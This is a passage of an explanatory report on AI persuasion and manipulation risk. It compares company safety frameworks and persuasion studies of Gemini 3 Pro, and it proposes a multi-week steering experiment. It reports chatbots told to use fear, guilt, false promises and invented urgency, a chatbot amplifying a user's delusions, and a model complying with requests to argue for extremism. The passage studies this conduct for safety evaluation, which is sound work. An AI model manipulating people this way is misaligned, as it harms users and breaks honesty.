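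The newer document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its Astra model.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

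Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold on September 22, 2025. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the newest the company lists, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company measures that harm against a world without generative AI and calls the threshold exploratory.

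The wording could cover months of conversation, but it concerns what the model can do to the people who talk to it, not how many of them there are. If a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind then considers how widely it plans to release the model, on the grounds that a small private release is less risky than a large public one.

Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover biological and other weapons, and AI systems that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A chatbot that did moderate harm to many users by manipulating them could therefore stay below every threshold in the framework.

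Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but it did not do significantly better than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come close to the lower level that would trigger a warning.

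The lack of a significant improvement is weak evidence that the newer model was no more persuasive. Even with 400 people per model, a comparison of how many changed their minds could be off by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The warning level matters more, because it would also detect a gradual rise across several generations of models. But in its account of the test, the company doesn't state how large an effect would trigger a warning, so outsiders can't tell how far Gemini 3 Pro was below that level.

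### One conversation against a set of cards

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the test for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented dietary supplements. A third of them read one-sided cards. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the AI, which had a hidden goal.

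Half of the chatbots were told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The other half had the same kind of goal but were told not to deceive people or make up information. The table compares the AI with the cards.

| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their original view more strongly | AI did better | AI did better, especially with manipulative instructions | AI without manipulative instructions did worse |
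| Switched sides | AI did better | AI did better | AI did better only with manipulative instructions |
| Made a commitment that cost no money | AI did better (signing a petition) | No clear difference (seeing a financial adviser) | No clear difference (seeing a health adviser) |
| Gave up or risked part of a bonus | No clear difference (donating) | AI did better (investing) | No clear difference (buying a trial supply) |

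The AI therefore changed beliefs more reliably than actions. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and US on most measures, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy studies, chatbots given manipulative instructions used at least one of the techniques in 30.3 percent of their replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the others, yet the two versions changed people's views about equally. Much of the measured effect could therefore have come from ordinary argument, and a model could score well by being honest and convincing. This is why Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

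In the earlier formula for total effect, the studies measure the effect per exposed person and set exposure at 100 percent. Like some of the survey experiments, they also compare a conversation with static text, which is a weakness because the AI could supply more information than the cards.

The studies also did not follow anyone beyond one session. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King lists audio, video, AI agents and deeply held personal beliefs as subjects for further tests, but not conversations that continue for weeks. The company could run such a test, since its researchers have followed people through five days of relationship advice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, so the Gemini 3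 Pro results are no longer a guide to the company's best model.

Whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful is a separate question. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. But outside testers who sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts for Google DeepMind found few overtly harmful replies. Neither test involved a person who might have been persuaded. The tests used different prompts and standards, so both findings could be right.

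### Harm as the measure in EU law

The EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models also covers the risk of harmful manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note that both documents define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

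A definition based on outcomes can in principle cover both channels, because a false article and a private conversation can do the same damage. But it is hard to apply before release, when the model hasn't harmed anyone yet and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test it. Google DeepMind's studies use invented funds and supplements for this reason. A company then has to infer from a small choice about a bonus whether its model could ruin someone financially.

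| Framework | Treatment of manipulation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Not tracked | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Listed, with no capability tiers | Misuse found after release, mainly coordinated campaigns |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | One conversation, in the tests of Gemini 3 Pro |
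| EU Code of Practice | Defined mainly by outcomes | Harm, which could come through either channel |

Other companies also assess the risk. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

The largest gap in manipulation tests is long conversations. The delusions, attachment and scams described earlier developed over days or months, so passing a test based on a single chat may provide no evidence about them.

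### The argument that exposure limits the danger

Some researchers think this gap matters little for now. Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and considers alarm about AI persuasion premature. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI outperforms champion debaters, but accept that audience size varies far more than persuasiveness.

Suppose the audiences of articles, posts and videos vary by a factor of a million, and their persuasiveness by a factor of ten. Total effect is reach multiplied by effect per person, so differences in reach would change it far more than differences in persuasiveness. An operator would therefore gain much more from a popular account than from a better language model.

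Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations, makes a related distinction between producing propaganda and persuading people with it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. These cases show that professional propagandists find AI useful, but not that anyone believed the results. DiResta treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

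The exposure argument fits most of the evidence on mass posting. It also partly explains the weak result in the eight-week covert trial, where the chatbot seldom had a chance to make its case. Getting people's attention is the step that most often fails, and a test that guarantees everyone's attention for five rounds of messages doesn't measure that step.

### The argument that low reach may not last

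The opposing argument, which is older than ChatGPT, starts from the fact that the people who influence us most, such as partners and close friends, spend a lot of time with us. No campaign could afford to give each voter that much attention, so campaigns have relied on brief messages with small effects. A chatbot can give millions of people hours of attention each. At that scale, even the influence of an opinionated friend would matter, so the chatbot would not need superhuman rhetoric. The effect of each conversation could also be temporary, as long as the user came back before it faded.

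On this view, the failures of LKM and similar operators show only that they had no audience. A different operator or channel could reach one. The Dark Clark campaign reached the public by using the authority of schools and the press, and chatbot companies already have an audience.

The value of a more persuasive model then depends on who has it. To use invented numbers, a new website might have 2,000 readers, while a popular chatbot might discuss a ballot measure with a million users.

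| | People exposed | Votes changed at 0.1 points per person | Votes changed at 5 points per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New website | 2,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Popular chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Even a fiftyfold improvement in persuasiveness would gain the website fewer than a hundred votes, while the same improvement in the chatbot could decide a close contest. The low reach of exposed operations is therefore a good reason to worry less about mass posting, but not to stop measuring how persuasive chatbots are.

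The company frameworks barely address the operator in the second row. Google DeepMind's threshold is about misuse, and the company considers background checks and limits on employees' access enough protection against misuse by insiders. The xAI employee's unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 suggests that such controls can fail. They also would not stop a company's leaders from using its chatbot to influence people.

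However, supporters of the older argument expected people not only to use AI assistants and companions but to trust them so much that the AI could shape their opinions. Many people now use such products every day, but in the eight-week trial, an everyday assistant barely moved opinion on a subject its users had not raised. No comparable trial has tested a companion that people love. A more general reason for doubt is that evolution has probably left few easy tricks for an AI to discover, since people have always had to deal with neighbours who wanted to manipulate them, and those who were easy to fool would often have lost out.

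The exposure argument is the better guide to the operations that companies have uncovered so far. It is much less reassuring for a chatbot that millions of people consult about a decision, because the company already has their attention and the users raise the subject themselves.

### From accidental harm to deliberate steering

Cases of users who developed delusions show that some people are vulnerable to long conversations with an agreeable chatbot. People who fear manipulative AI often cite these cases, arguing that if a chatbot can do this by accident, one that was trying could do much worse. But the cases aren't evidence that a model could pick a particular person and lead them to a belief it had chosen.

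One problem is that users, not the chatbots, chose the direction in these cases. Allan Brooks raised the subject of mathematics, and ChatGPT then made his ideas grander. In the mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues, too, the user's early opinions set the direction. An operator with a goal would need the chatbot to praise every step towards it and show little enthusiasm for anything else. This might work, but the user could also lose interest or seek praise elsewhere.

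The chatbots also did not choose whom they affected. We hear about the users who were affected but not about the many others who had similar conversations without harm. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users causes a delusion in one of every 10,000 (an invented rate). That would be 10,000 people, a serious public health problem. But someone trying to use the chatbot to delude one particular official would have only a 0.01 percent chance of success if that official was a typical user.

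The best evidence of deliberate steering comes from experiments that give the AI a position to argue for. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48 percent of people who at first opposed the position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of human persuaders. Some would have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway, so the gap between the AI and the humans is more informative than the 48 percent. The AI can move people towards a chosen position, and this doesn't depend on their being unwell.

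This result falls far short of control over a chosen person. About half of the opponents did not change sides. The debaters had picked policies they expected to be easy to argue for, and participants had little to lose by changing their minds. Most of the average effect had faded months later. To carry out a plan through someone else, a manipulator would need that person to accept something despite having much to lose, and to keep believing it long enough to act.

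Scammers get some of this without choosing their victims, because they advertise, wait for susceptible people to answer and drop anyone who seems doubtful. A political operator could look for lonely or distressed users in the same way, and a chatbot company would have the conversations needed to find them. This would be serious manipulation, but it would not give anyone power over a particular judge or minister.

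The operator who cloned an Iranian activist's account came closer to choosing targets, because the activist's contacts were specific people. The case is evidence that the operator tried to do this, but not that they were able to.

Better tests could help show whether chatbots can deliberately steer people's beliefs, as opposed to harming them by accident. Researchers could randomly assign each participant a harmless belief, such as a preference between two unfamiliar hobbies, and have a chatbot try to instill it over several weeks. They could then count how many people adopted the belief and acted on it, and check whether the chatbot had predicted who would. Success with most participants, including those it had predicted would resist, would be much stronger evidence of a dangerous ability than any number of accidental delusions.

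Unintended harm is also worth testing for. A chatbot that cannot steer users toward a chosen goal could still harm them by agreeing with them. Google DeepMind's threshold covers the misuse of a model's manipulative abilities, and OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are organised campaigns, so neither fits a case where a user develops a delusion that nobody intended.
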